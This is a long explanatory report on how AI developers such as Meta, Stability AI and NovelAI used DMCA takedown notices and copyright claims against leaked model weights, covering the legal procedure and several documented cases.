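# Takedown notices and copyright claims over leaked AI model weights

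## What leaks when weights leak, and how a takedown notice works

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. The developer, the company that trains the model, stores them in files, and anyone who has the files can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. Others keep them on their own servers or share them with a limited group under conditions, but copies sometimes leak. The developer's usual legal response is a DMCA notice, a formal request under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 that a website remove material the sender says infringes copyright. Meta, Stability AI and NovelAI have sent such notices to GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and to Hugging Face, a similar site for AI models.

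### The file and its copies

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. A large language model has billions of them. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, an essay from a European think tank, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behavior. Running the model also takes a program that arranges the numbers in the right order, but such programs are short, often public, and contain nothing produced by training. A copied weights file therefore does everything the original does. Its holder can run it without the training data or the developer's computers, and the developer cannot switch the copy off.

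The files are large, but people can shrink them by quantizing, which means storing each number at lower precision. This saves a lot of space but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Debian, a free operating system, distributes a quantizing tool whose documentation lists the 7-billion-weight version of the first LLaMA at 13 GB before quantizing and 3.9 GB after. A model needs as much memory as disk space, so the smaller file runs on an ordinary laptop. A newer edition of the documentation lists the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 at 1,625.1 GB before quantizing and 249.1 GB after, which is small enough for a portable drive.

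A holder can also train the weights further, which is far cheaper than the original training and can add skills or remove safeguards. CFG counts thousands of versions on Hugging Face with the safety training deliberately removed, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that nobody can recall a model after its release. Both works concern weights that developers published on purpose, but the same technical facts apply to a leaked file. Quantizing and further training both produce what this report calls a derivative model. It is a new file with different contents and often a new name, so it is harder for a developer to find.

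Copies of a leaked model sit in three kinds of places: repositories, private disks, and torrents. A repository is a project's folder of files on a host such as GitHub or Hugging Face, where a company controls the storage and can delete the file. Only the owner of a private disk can delete a copy stored there, and the developer will rarely know that the copy exists.

A torrent lets users share a file directly between their own computers. The person who starts one makes a small index file that divides the shared file into pieces of equal size, commonly 256 KB, and lists a hash for each piece, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents (Cohen 2008, *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification*). Downloaders fetch pieces from one another, check each piece against its fingerprint, and pass on what they have while they are still collecting the rest. In the basic design, a server called a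 tracker tells them who else is taking part. *DHT Protocol* (Loewenstern and Norberg 2008) describes how torrents can work without a tracker by keeping the contact list on the participants' own computers. *Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files* (Hazel and Norberg 2008) lets people join a torrent without first having the index file. They use a magnet link, a line of text whose only required part is a fingerprint of the index, usually 40 characters long. A downloader's program uses this fingerprint to find other participants and gets the index from them. Anyone can paste a magnet link into a chat or forum post, and it leads to the full model as long as some participants between them still share all the pieces. There is no central host that could delete the file.

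### Copyright, trade secret and contract

A developer whose weights have leaked can look to three bodies of law. The first is copyright, which gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it. Copyright binds everyone, including someone who finds the file online and has never dealt with the developer.

Trade secret law protects information that has value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It applies to people who improperly acquire, use or disclose the secret, and to people who receive it when they know, or should know, that someone else did so.

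A contract, such as the license terms a researcher accepts before downloading a model, creates whatever duties the parties agree on, but it binds only those parties. Someone who downloads the file from a torrent without accepting any terms therefore owes the developer nothing under the contract.

Only copyright has a takedown procedure written into US statute. GitHub tells its users that the DMCA process is only for complaints about copyright infringement. A developer that wants a quick removal by this route must therefore claim copyright in its weights, even though it is unsettled whether weights are copyrightable.

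### What a notice must contain

Section 512 of the Copyright Act sets out the procedure, and the full text is in govinfo's *Title 17*, the government's edition of the code. Under its central provision, known as the safe harbor, a host owes no copyright damages for files its users upload if it knew of no infringement, did not profit directly from infringement it could control, and "expeditiously" removes material after receiving a valid notice. The host must also name an agent to receive notices and have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

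To be valid, a notice must contain substantially these elements:

- the signature of someone authorized to act for the rights holder;
- the copyrighted work that the sender says the user has infringed;
- the material to remove, with enough information for the host to find it;
- contact details for the sender;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the copyright owner, its agent nor the law authorizes the use;
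- a statement that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the rights holder.

The sender of a takedown notice swears, under penalty of perjury, only to having authority to act for the owner of the right. The claim that the file infringes requires a good-faith belief but is not sworn. Even the sworn part carries little practical risk. The law professor Goldman (2025), in *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options*, remarks that nobody has ever faced a perjury prosecution over it.

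The sender also doesn't have to prove that a copyright exists. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's public guide, *Section 512 of Title 17*, a claimant can send a notice without registering the work. The owner of a US work needs to register it only in order to sue. A developer can therefore get a host to remove weights before any official has considered whether copyright covers them.

The location requirement matters more for weights than it might for a single song. The Copyright Office says a sender will often need to give specific web addresses, and it lists "a different instance of the material" among the reasons a work may still be online after a takedown, so someone has to find and report each copy. Large companies often leave this to a law firm or agency, which is why Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, distinguishes the sender of a notice from the "principal" whose rights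 are at stake.

### Removal comes first

Once a valid notice arrives, the host removes the material and then tells the uploader. Neither a judge nor the host evaluates the claim beforehand. GitHub, for example, checks whether a notice meets the formal requirements and leaves the merits to the parties. Section 512 requires hosts to act "expeditiously" but doesn't set a number of days, and the Copyright Office expects large hosts to move faster than small ones.

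The incentives favor removal. A host isn't liable for taking a file down in good faith, even if the file turns out to be lawful, as long as it notifies the uploader and handles any reply in the prescribed way. If it leaves the file up, it loses its safe harbor for that file. Statutory damages ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 for willful infringement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

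Still, hosts don't have to comply with a takedown notice. The Copyright Office calls a response "always voluntary", since the safe harbor is a defense that a host may choose to forgo. Forgoing it became less risky on March 25, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving customers after a monitoring company reported more than 160,000 instances of infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Court reversed. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement is not enough. Two justices objected that internet providers now have little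 reason to follow the DMCA at all.

A host's position differs somewhat from that of Cox, which sold internet connections and stored no files. The decision also leaves in place the separate rule on providers that profit directly from infringement they could stop. But the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make suits against online platforms harder in general, and ignoring a notice about a leaked model was riskier for a host before March 2026 than it is today.

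### The counter-notice

An uploader who thinks the removal was wrong can send the host a counter-notice. The Digital Media Law Project notes that there is no fixed deadline but advises against unreasonable delay. The counter-notice must identify the removed material and its former location, and the uploader must state under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the host removed it through "mistake or misidentification". Unlike the claimant, who swears only to having authority to act for the copyright owner, the uploader swears to a belief about the dispute itself.

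The uploader must also sign, give a name, address and telephone number, agree to accept legal papers from the claimant, and consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court. For someone abroad, that means a court in any district where the host may be found. The host must forward a copy to the claimant, so a person who posted leaked weights under a pseudonym would be revealing their identity to the company most likely to sue them. An uploader who doesn't respond can still be identified, because the claimant can ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the host to identify them, and the clerk must issue it if the papers are in order.

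GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* gives examples of mistakes that uploaders have alleged: the claimant does not hold the copyright, the uploader has a license, or the use is fair use, which the law permits without the owner's consent. An uploader who thinks that nobody can hold copyright in model weights would presumably allege the first.

To keep its statutory protection against a claim by the uploader, the host must restore the material no sooner than 10 and no later than 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the claimant first notifies the host that it has filed a lawsuit for an order restraining the uploader. The claimant can count on only the first 10 of those days, because the host may restore the file from then on. For a US work, the claimant also needs a registration before it can sue. It must therefore either let the file come back or submit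 its copyright claim to the Copyright Office and then a court. Goldman (2026), in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?*, points out that the law does not compel hosts to honor a counter-notice. A host that declines only loses its statutory protection against the uploader's claim.

### Liability for false statements

Section 512(f) makes a person liable for damages, costs and attorneys' fees if they knowingly and materially misrepresent that material is infringing, or that a host removed it by mistake. Courts have read "knowingly" strictly. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a 2016 appeal over a 29-second home video of two children dancing to a Prince song, one of more than 200 YouTube videos listed in a notice from Universal. The court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, and that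 the victim of a false notice can recover nominal damages without proving financial loss. But it also held that a sender who sincerely believes the material is infringing is not liable, even if the belief is unreasonable and the judges would have reached the opposite conclusion.

A federal court in Massachusetts has since ruled the same way. The city of Waltham's public access television station had sent notices against fifteen videos by a group of volunteer journalists, and YouTube disabled the group's channel days before a local election. The station employee behind the notices had read about fair use and watched a short video on it, but had ignored several relevant facts. The court found that this was enough for good faith. EFF, the digital rights organization that represents the journalists, plans to appeal.

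A section 512(f) claim over weights faces a further obstacle. In October 2025 a California federal court held, in a dispute between two washing machine sellers, that section 512(f) does not cover false statements about who wrote or owns a work. *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a Michigan court that had ruled differently a year earlier, finding that the senders of some notices broke the law because they had no copyright interest in the material at all. If the California reading prevails, the section may not cover a developer that claims a copyright it does not have. And while the copyright status of weights is unsettled, most developers could truthfully say they believed their claim was valid, so section 512(f) seems to pose little risk to them.

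The legal risk may be greater for uploaders. In March 2026 another California court let a claim go forward against a lawyer who had filed counter-notices for 17 videos, allegedly without watching them. YouTube had never restored the videos, but the court accepted the threat of restoration as sufficient harm. Goldman contrasts this with courts' leniency toward copyright owners who send notices in bulk without review, and he thinks people who understand the risks may rationally accept a bogus takedown. Most plaintiffs who win under section 512(f) win by default because the defendant never answers. One such plaintiff asked for about $120,000 in 2026, and a magistrate judge recommended about $19,000.

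### An invented example

Suppose a fictional US developer, Corvane, shares a language model with a few outside testers, and one of them passes it to a friend. The friend, who has signed no agreement with Corvane, uploads the file to a host. In her counter-notice, she will argue that nobody holds copyright in it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, March 2 | The friend uploads the 13 GB weights file to a public repository. |
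| Wednesday, March 4 | Corvane's law firm sends a notice to the host's agent, with the repository's address. |
| Thursday, March 5 | The host disables the repository and emails the friend. |
| Monday, March 9 | She sends a counter-notice. The host forwards it to Corvane the same day. |
| Monday, March 23 | The tenth business day passes with no word of a lawsuit. |
| Tuesday, March 24 | The host restores the repository, three days before its deadline of Friday, March 27. |

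The file was offline for 19 days, and nobody ruled on whether it infringed anything. It had been public for three days before that, and the notice did not affect the copies other people had downloaded by then. If Corvane had registered a copyright, sued the friend by Friday, March 20, and told the host, the repository would have stayed disabled while the case went to a judge.

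## Meta's notices over LLaMA

The real case closest to Corvane's began on February 24, 2023, when Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta published the program that runs the models but gave the weights only to applicants it approved, case by case, from academia, industry laboratories, government and civil society. The license was noncommercial and meant for research, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* also asserted ownership by requiring licensees who distributed a copy to include the license text and a line naming Meta as the copyright holder.

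The restriction lasted a week. On Friday, March 3, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and it spread quickly across the internet, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, and the same day a GitHub user proposed adding the magnet link to the instructions in Meta's own LLaMA repository. On March 4, another proposal listed copies on Hugging Face. According to Vice, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

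### The request to Hugging Face

Meta went to Hugging Face first. Its request is dated March 6, 2023, three days after the torrent appeared, in Hugging Face's public list of takedown requests. A staff member, osanseviero, announced the request in *Legal issue(s)*, a thread on one of the pages it concerned. That page was a Space, which runs a small application. Meta had called the Space an unauthorized distribution of its property and "a copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use". The staff member wrote that Hugging Face was investigating and asked both the owner and Meta to comment, in public if possible. No comment from Meta is visible in the thread. The message also linked to a discussion at a second repository, ricecake/LLaMA, and someone replied that the link was dead.

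Vice reported the takedown requests on March 7 and quoted almost the same message, except that the target was a "published model", so Meta had evidently complained about at least one model repository as well as the Space. Vice attributed the message to GitHub, apparently by mistake, since Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had shared it and the wording matches the message on Hugging Face. Delangue also cautioned users against uploading LLaMA's weights. The model repository was already offline.

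It is unclear whether Meta's request to Hugging Face was a complete DMCA notice. The LLaMA file in Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* is 161 bytes long, enough for a sentence or two. The notice that GitHub later published is almost twenty times as long. Either Meta sent Hugging Face a much less formal request, or Hugging Face published only a small part of it.

### The notice to GitHub

Two weeks later Meta (2023) turned to GitHub, with a notice dated March 20 that GitHub posted on March 21. An outside company, OpSec Online, wrote and sent it on Meta's behalf. Its target was a repository called llama-dl. Set against the elements that section 512 asks for, the notice looks like this:

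| Element | What Meta's agent supplied |
|---|---|
| Signature | A name at OpSec Online, which GitHub blacked out before publishing |
| The copyrighted work | "LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI)" and a link to Meta's blog post |
| The material to remove | The address of llama-dl, and a sentence about its forks |
| Contact details | Supplied, and also blacked out |
| Good-faith belief | A statement that neither the copyright owner, its agent nor the law authorized the use |
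| Accuracy and authority | A statement that the information is accurate, and a sworn statement of authority to act for the owner |

The notice contains every required element but gives little detail about the work. The blog post announces LLaMA and explains who may apply for it, but does not contain the model. The notice does not use the word "weights" or give a file name, version or copyright registration number. Since Meta had itself published the program that runs LLaMA, a reader has to infer that the complaint concerns the weights. The agent also gave no reason why copyright would cover them, and section 512 doesn't require one.

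Like the request to Hugging Face, the notice alleges that the unauthorized distribution of Meta's property "constitutes copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use". Of these, only copyright infringement belongs in a DMCA notice. "Improper/unauthorized use" has no settled meaning in copyright law and could equally describe a broken license or a stolen trade secret. The wording is weak evidence of a legal strategy, because the text reads like a form letter. The agent objected to people who "exhibit" Meta's property and to the "streaming" of content, words that suit a film better than model weights. Later in the notice, the agent did commit Meta to a copyright claim by swearing to act for "the owner of an exclusive right that is allegedly infringed".

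Meta's agent listed the address of only one repository in the notice. But the agent also wrote that they had reviewed a "representative number" of llama-dl's forks, without saying how many, and believed that all or most of them infringed to the same extent as the original. GitHub has a special rule for fork networks of more than 100 repositories, and because of the agent's statement about the forks, it disabled the whole network of 403 repositories, including llama-dl.

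Meta also wanted GitHub to take "appropriate actions" against the account holder. Whether GitHub did anything beyond disabling the repositories is not public.

### A script that pointed to the weights

The account belonged to Shawn Presser, a research scientist. Writing as shawwn in *llama-dl*, he said he had found a download script among the torrent's files. The script contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, and the link still worked. By March 5 he had put the script on GitHub for others to use.

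Meta shut off the link a couple of hours after the repository went up. Presser then copied all the files to R2, Cloudflare's storage service, and changed the script to fetch them from there. By his measurements, downloading all 219 GB took 19 minutes through Meta's link and 98 minutes from R2. He estimated about six hours for the torrent. He checked the downloaded files with a torrent program, which found them identical to the leaked ones.

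Shutting off the link required no lawyer or cooperation from a host, and it took effect within hours. Meta may also have been able to use the link to identify the leaker. Presser's account implies that each approved applicant received a separate link, and if so, Meta could presumably trace this one to a person who had accepted the license.

An early copy of the repository, shawwn's *llama-dl* (2023), contains only a page of explanation and the script, with no weights. This copy dates from the night when Presser was still setting up the mirror on R2, so other files could have been added afterward, but the later version of his page also presents llama-dl as a script that fetches the files from elsewhere.

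Someone who uploads the weights to GitHub copies and distributes them, which infringes copyright if weights are copyrightable at all. A short script contains no part of the model. It contains web addresses, which GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns claimants are generally not copyrightable. Meta could therefore object to llama-dl only because of what people did with it. US law holds some people liable for infringement that others commit with their help, but the claimant must show that the others infringed and that the helper was involved closely enough. A script that does nothing except download LLaMA might well meet even the strict test of the *Cox* decision of 2026. Courts in 2023 could also rely on a broader rule, under which knowing about the infringement and materially contributing to it was enough.

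Section 512's takedown procedure leaves room for a complaint of this kind. A sender can identify material that is "the subject of infringing activity" as well as material that infringes, and a separate provision covers services that link to infringing files stored elsewhere. Meta's agent wrote that GitHub was "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of Meta's property, but did not state which of the two llama-dl was doing.

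Presser had made a complete copy of the weights on R2 and invited the public to download it, so a claim against him over that mirror would not have depended on what other people did. But Meta's notice doesn't mention R2, and GitHub could not delete anything there. Disabling llama-dl would have broken the one-line command that Presser recommended, because it first fetched the script from GitHub. Anyone who had saved the script could keep using it as long as the mirror stayed up.

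Presser wrote of the model, "The torrent isn't going anywhere." He conceded that using a private link meant for someone else might be illegal, but he expected Meta to leave people alone because suing them would hurt its reputation among researchers. He warned, however, that anyone who built a paid service on LLaMA should expect to hear from the company's lawyers.

### The counter-notice and the repository's return

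After the takedown Presser gave a language model the text of Meta's notice and asked for a reply to it, on the basis that neural networks trained on public data are not copyrightable. He published the result as the model had drafted it, with the date March 31, 2023, and with blanks where his name and address would go. The draft makes four arguments:

1. LLaMA's training data was publicly available and mostly in the public domain, so nobody can hold copyright in the result.
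2. Neural networks mainly learn facts, ideas and concepts, which copyright does not protect.
3. The information in the model and the way the model expresses it cannot be separated. Copyright law has a rule for such cases, the merger doctrine, which denies protection to an expression when there is no other practical way to express the idea.
4. The weights are the product of mathematical algorithms. They serve a function and are not creative expression.

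The first argument wrongly equates "publicly available" with "public domain", since a book or web page can be free to read and still be under copyright. Lawyers also raise versions of the other three as objections to copyright in weights.

The draft never mentions that llama-dl contained a script and no weights. All four of its arguments concern the model, because Presser's request had been about the model. The omitted point was the only one that depended on the facts of his own repository, and he could have made it without asking anyone to decide whether weights are copyrightable. His mirror on R2 would have limited the argument.

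The best available account of what followed is a summary of Kali Hays's Business Insider reporting in *3 Count*, Plagiarism Today's column on copyright news. According to it, the user filed a counter-notice arguing that the content did not qualify for copyright protection, GitHub restored the content, and Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. The argument is consistent with Presser's draft, but that doesn't establish whether or when he sent it. If he sent it on March 31, the statutory window for restoring the repository ran from April 14 to April 20.

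Other evidence suggests that llama-dl returned. A version of the project's page from after the takedown is available. SourcePulse, a site that tracks GitHub projects, still linked to the repository in its entry *llama-dl by shawwn* three years after the repository was created. By then, 4,143 users had marked the repository as a favorite.

The return of llama-dl also suggests that Meta did not sue, because a timely suit against Presser should have kept it offline under the counter-notice rules. No later suit has come to light either. In December 2024, the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley wrote in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that no developer had tried to enforce a model's terms of use through damages or a court order. They were discussing license terms rather than takedown notices, but they would probably have known about a suit by Meta over LLaMA.

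### What Meta said, and whether it gave up

Meta said little about copyright in public. Its spokesperson told Vice that LLaMA "was shared for research purposes", did not deny the leak, and acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. On March 8, two days after the request to Hugging Face, Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would not discontinue its open research practice. Meta was thus defending the practice of sharing weights while asking hosts to remove them. These positions are consistent if Meta wanted to control who received the files, but no one at Meta gave that explanation in these statements.

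Plagiarism Today reports that commentators such as Franklin Graves at IP Watchdog found it ironic that Meta had trained LLaMA on many copyrighted works without permission and then used copyright to protect the model.

Meta's conduct after the spring of 2023 suggests that it gave up on takedowns. It let llama-dl come back, and on July 18, less than four months after its notice to GitHub, it released Llama 2 and made the weights available for many commercial uses. Hugging Face's list of takedown requests, in a version that runs to July 2024, has fifteen entries, and the only one from Meta is its request of March 2023. The list is weaker evidence because it is incomplete. The folder behind it contains a file on a July 2023 request that the list omits.

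These facts fit several explanations. Meta may have concluded that removals were pointless once the torrent was out. It may have decided that a model it was about to replace was no longer worth a dispute. Its lawyers may also have wanted to avoid a lawsuit, since Meta would have had to register a copyright in LLaMA and defend it in court, where a judge might have ruled that weights are not copyrightable. Nothing Meta has published about LLaMA settles the matter, and "gave up" may be the wrong description. Meta had stopped choosing who could have the weights, but Llama 2 still came with a license that set conditions on their use. Henderson and Lemley quote a term that forbade using the model or its output to improve any other large language model.

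On June 6, 2023, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask about the company's response to the leak. Josh Hawley was the senior Republican on the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Richard Blumenthal was its chair. In the letter, which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023), they put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They considered the spread of the weights regrettable but predictable, described the protections as "seemingly minimal", and said Meta should have known what would happen.

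They asked nine questions and wanted answers by June 15. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what safeguards it had used to keep the model from the public. Those safeguards would also matter if Meta ever claimed LLaMA as a trade secret. They also asked what Meta had done to track the distribution and use of LLaMA, and requested documentation "including any DMCA takedown notices, cease and desist letters, or similar efforts".

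Meta sent at least two notices over LLaMA, the published requests to Hugging Face and GitHub. It may also have sent cease-and-desist letters, which go directly to the person concerned and are not published by hosts. A full answer to Hawley's letter would have shown whether Meta sent other notices, but his office posted the letter without a reply from Meta, so the number of cease-and-desist letters remains unknown.

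### The Heretic notice of 2026

In May 2026 Meta's representatives sent another legal notice over Llama, this time to the Heretic Free Software Project, which makes a tool for modifying language models and had published modified versions of Llama. The project said it had received the formal notice electronically from a services provider representing Meta, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a post on the Reddit forum LocalLLaMA. The project then removed all Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled.

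In its mocking statement, signed "p-e-w, Chief Heretic", the project announced that it was "recanting" the Llama derivatives, as if before a church court. It also called the circumstances of Llama's own creation legally and ethically questionable, a complaint close to the one Graves had made about the 2023 notices. At the same time, the project copied its code to Codeberg, a code-hosting site in Germany, and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any single provider.

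AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that the notice's specific claims had not been fully disclosed, and suggests a breach of the Llama license as the likely explanation. That is a reasonable guess, since Meta had by then been publishing Llama weights for almost three years and could hardly have objected to the project merely having them. It is unclear whether the notice relied on copyright, contract or something else, such as Meta's trademark in the Llama name.

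The license contains terms that a publisher of modified models could easily break. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for example, anyone who distributes a model they created or improved using Llama must begin its name with "Llama". Copies of Llama itself must include a text file with a Meta copyright notice. Other terms restrict use. Henderson and Lemley quote a comment to a US government agency in which Meta pointed to its acceptable use policy for Llama 2, which prohibits certain high-risk uses. The published accounts do not establish which version of Llama the project had modified or which of these terms applied to it.

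A breach of this kind would differ from the 2023 leak because the user had Meta's permission to use the weights. Nobody had authorized the person who posted LLaMA on 4chan to share it, and those who downloaded it there had no license from Meta. Llama's later users could get the weights from Meta by accepting its terms, so a dispute with one of them is about whether that person followed the terms. Someone who broke the naming rule could fix the breach by renaming the model, but there is no comparable way to repair a leak. Meta also could not argue that the weights were secret, because it had published them itself.

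Meta could add a contract claim to a copyright claim against a licensee. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this helps developers much. They argue that licenses depend on copyright in the licensed material, that weights are probably not copyrightable, and that some courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows. A contract with the Heretic project would also give Meta no claim against someone else who downloaded a modified Llama from the project.

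The procedure may have differed too. Techyon describes a notice sent to the project and mentions no request to a host. If Meta made no such request, the DMCA's rules did not apply, so the project had no statutory counter-notice to file and no host had a deadline for restoring the models. The project could comply, negotiate, or keep the models up and wait to see if Meta sued. It complied, so no court examined the claim, whatever it was.

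## Other leaked models, with and without a notice

The Heretic project was a licensee that may have broken Meta's terms. In an earlier dispute, from October 2022, Stability AI wanted Hugging Face to remove model weights published by Runway, which makes AI tools for artists and filmmakers. Runway had a much better claim to the weights than Heretic did because it had helped create the model.

### Stability AI against Runway

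Runway put the weights for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that turns written descriptions into images, on Hugging Face under its own account. Stability AI, which had supplied computing power for the training, asked Hugging Face to take them down. Hugging Face dates the request to October 20, 2022. A Hugging Face staff member, julien-c, wrote in a public thread on the repository's page that Stability had called the model "a leak of their IP". IP, or intellectual property, covers copyrights, patents, trade secrets and similar rights, so the phrase did not identify a specific right.

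Hugging Face flagged the repository as disputed but left it up. The staff member explained that Hugging Face was still waiting for a formal legal request and did not know what agreements, if any, the two companies had. So Stability had apparently not sent a DMCA notice yet, and nobody had sworn to be acting for a copyright owner. Hugging Face's file on the request is 104 bytes long, even shorter than the one on LLaMA.

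Runway's chief executive replied in the thread, describing version 1.5 as a continuation of work by Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich. He noted that the model had come out under an open license, denied any breach, and thanked Stability "for the compute donation to retrain the original model". By calling it a donation, he implied that Stability had contributed to the training without acquiring the model.

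If weights are copyrightable, the law would probably favor Runway on this point. In the United States, a copyright belongs first to the people who created the work, or to their employer if they made it as part of their jobs. Transferring ownership requires a signed document, so paying for the computers is not enough. Stability could still have had a case if Runway had agreed in writing to hand over the rights or hold the model back. Some commenters in the thread assumed such an agreement existed, but nobody produced one.

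Stability's lawyers withdrew the request, and Hugging Face removed the warning and closed the thread, apparently within about a day. Stability never posted its side, so outsiders could only guess at its reasons. One commenter thought the company had either misunderstood the license or mistaken the model for a different one, and had also realized how much bad press it would get. Others believed Stability had been delaying version 1.5 because Anna Eshoo, a California congresswoman, had complained to federal officials about the images people could make with Stable Diffusion. If they were right, Stability was using the request to control the timing of the release.

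One commenter argued more broadly that nobody could steal version 1.5, or any other model descended from Stable Diffusion, because Stable Diffusion's license gave everyone an irrevocable right to distribute the model and its derivatives. Version 1.5 was a derivative, made by further training version 1.2. The argument was a reasonable defense of Runway, which had made version 1.5 and chosen to publish it. It is weaker when a company trains a derivative model and keeps it private, because the license terms the commenter quoted allow people to distribute derivatives but do not require anyone who makes one to release it. The commenter nevertheless applied the argument to NovelAI, whose own models had leaked two weeks earlier.

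### NovelAI's model and code

NovelAI is a paid service for writing stories and generating images. Its operator, the US company Anlatan, built the image generator by training Stable Diffusion on anime-style pictures and launched it on October 3, 2022. iiab.live's copy of the Wikipedia article *NovelAI* dates the breach of the service's systems to October 6. Copies of the model and of Anlatan's source code soon circulated.

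Anlatan complained to at least three hosts, starting with Google on November 12. A user later reposted the text of two notices on Hugging Face under the title *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, alleging that another image model, Anything v3.0, infringes copyright. Other users dismissed the post as spam. The notices don't mention Anything v3.0, so they don't support the allegation, but the user gave their reference numbers in the Lumen archive, where anyone can check them.

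In both notices, Anlatan objected to a notebook on Colab, a Google service for running code in a browser. It wrote that people were using the notebook to distribute "leaked checkpoint" files (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights). Google's form would not accept a Colab address, so Anlatan gave a Google Drive address instead. For the original work, it gave an address on its own website, novelai.net. Meta's agent later similarly linked to a blog post. Neither developer could easily have linked to the original weights, since they were complaining that the weights were not supposed to be online. A host that receives such a notice therefore has nothing to compare the file with, and has to rely on the file's name or the sender's word.

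The notice to Hugging Face followed on November 22, and GitHub published a third complaint on November 30, in which Anlatan (2022) claimed to be the original copyright owner and named a repository called ImageAI-4chan-lowvram-ver. Anlatan alleged that the repository's front page linked to downloads of leaked software and that one of its folders held code the user had copied from Hydra, part of the system behind NovelAI's service. It also said it had now caught the same user distributing its model and code twice.

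Anlatan had a much stronger claim over the copied folder than Meta had against llama-dl. US copyright law expressly protects computer programs, so GitHub could act on the Hydra code without anyone having to decide whether weights are copyrightable. Anlatan's claim over the links was weaker. It asserted an "exclusive right to control distribution of means to access NovelAI", which is not among the rights that copyright gives an author. A different part of the DMCA restricts tools for getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, but Anlatan said on GitHub's form that it did not use such locks. It would therefore have had to argue, like Meta, that someone who links to infringing copies shares responsibility for the infringement.

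Anlatan also listed 23 forks by address, whereas Meta's agent later relied on a sample. Sixteen of the 23 had "NovelAI" in their names where the original had "ImageAI". A fork normally keeps the name the original had when it was copied, so the owner probably renamed the repository after most of the forks were made. A search for the new name alone would have missed those sixteen.

GitHub contacted the owners of some or all of the repositories before disabling any, so that they could make changes. An owner could in principle have kept a repository online by deleting the Hydra folder and the links. None of this affected copies on other sites. The Hugging Face user SurpassHR uploaded a 4.27 GB checkpoint to the repository *ModelBackup* with the description "NovelAI Leak", and the file was still there about two years later. The uploader tagged the repository with the GPL, a free software license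 that only the owner of the rights could validly grant. The description does not prove that the file is genuine, but a search for "NovelAI leak" would have found it.

### Stability's requests over SDXL

Stability complained to Hugging Face again, about a leak of SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. The messages about the complaint are undated, but it presumably came shortly before Stability released SDXL to the public in July 2023. This time no other company claimed to have made the model.

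In one case, the leaked SDXL files were in a repository with other models. A Hugging Face staff member, multimodalart, told the uploader that the company had found content matching Stability's "alleged intellectual property", and that anyone who wanted to keep the other models should remove the infringing files as soon as possible. The staff member said Hugging Face would make the repository private in the meantime, and the uploader could make it public again once the leaked model was gone. The uploader replied, "I deleted the folder with the SDXL model files", and the staff member closed the thread.

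The staff member had asked for a force-push, a kind of deletion that replaces the repository's history. Hugging Face repositories keep their history, so after an ordinary deletion, visitors can still open an earlier version and download the file. The uploader did not say which kind of deletion it was. If it was an ordinary one, anyone could still have downloaded the weights from the old versions after the repository reopened.

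Hugging Face disabled another repository outright. Its notice, *Access to this model has been disabled*, does not name the model but gives the same reason in almost the same words, including "alleged intellectual property". By writing "alleged", Hugging Face avoided endorsing Stability's claim while acting on it. Neither message mentions copyright, the DMCA or a counter-notice. Hugging Face told the first uploader that it was following its content policy. A host can remove files under its own rules whether or not any law protects them, and the uploader then has no statutory way to get them restored.

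Hugging Face hid or disabled the SDXL repositories, although the claim was as vague as the one in the Runway dispute, when it had left version 1.5 online while it waited for a formal request. One difference is that Runway was a known company that had worked on the model and could plausibly claim the right to publish it. As one commenter pointed out, Hugging Face had added another of Runway's Stable Diffusion models to its software library before the dispute. The SDXL uploader who answered claimed no right to publish and complied. Hugging Face may also have changed its practice between the two cases, or received a fuller request from Stability the second time.

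Hugging Face's index lists another request from Stability, dated May 28, 2024, but doesn't identify the model or repository. By then Stability had published several models under licenses with conditions. The request could just as easily have concerned a breach of one of those licenses as a leak, so this report doesn't count it as a leak. The SDXL requests are missing from the index, which has no entry from Stability between October 2022 and May 2024.

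### Mistral and miqu

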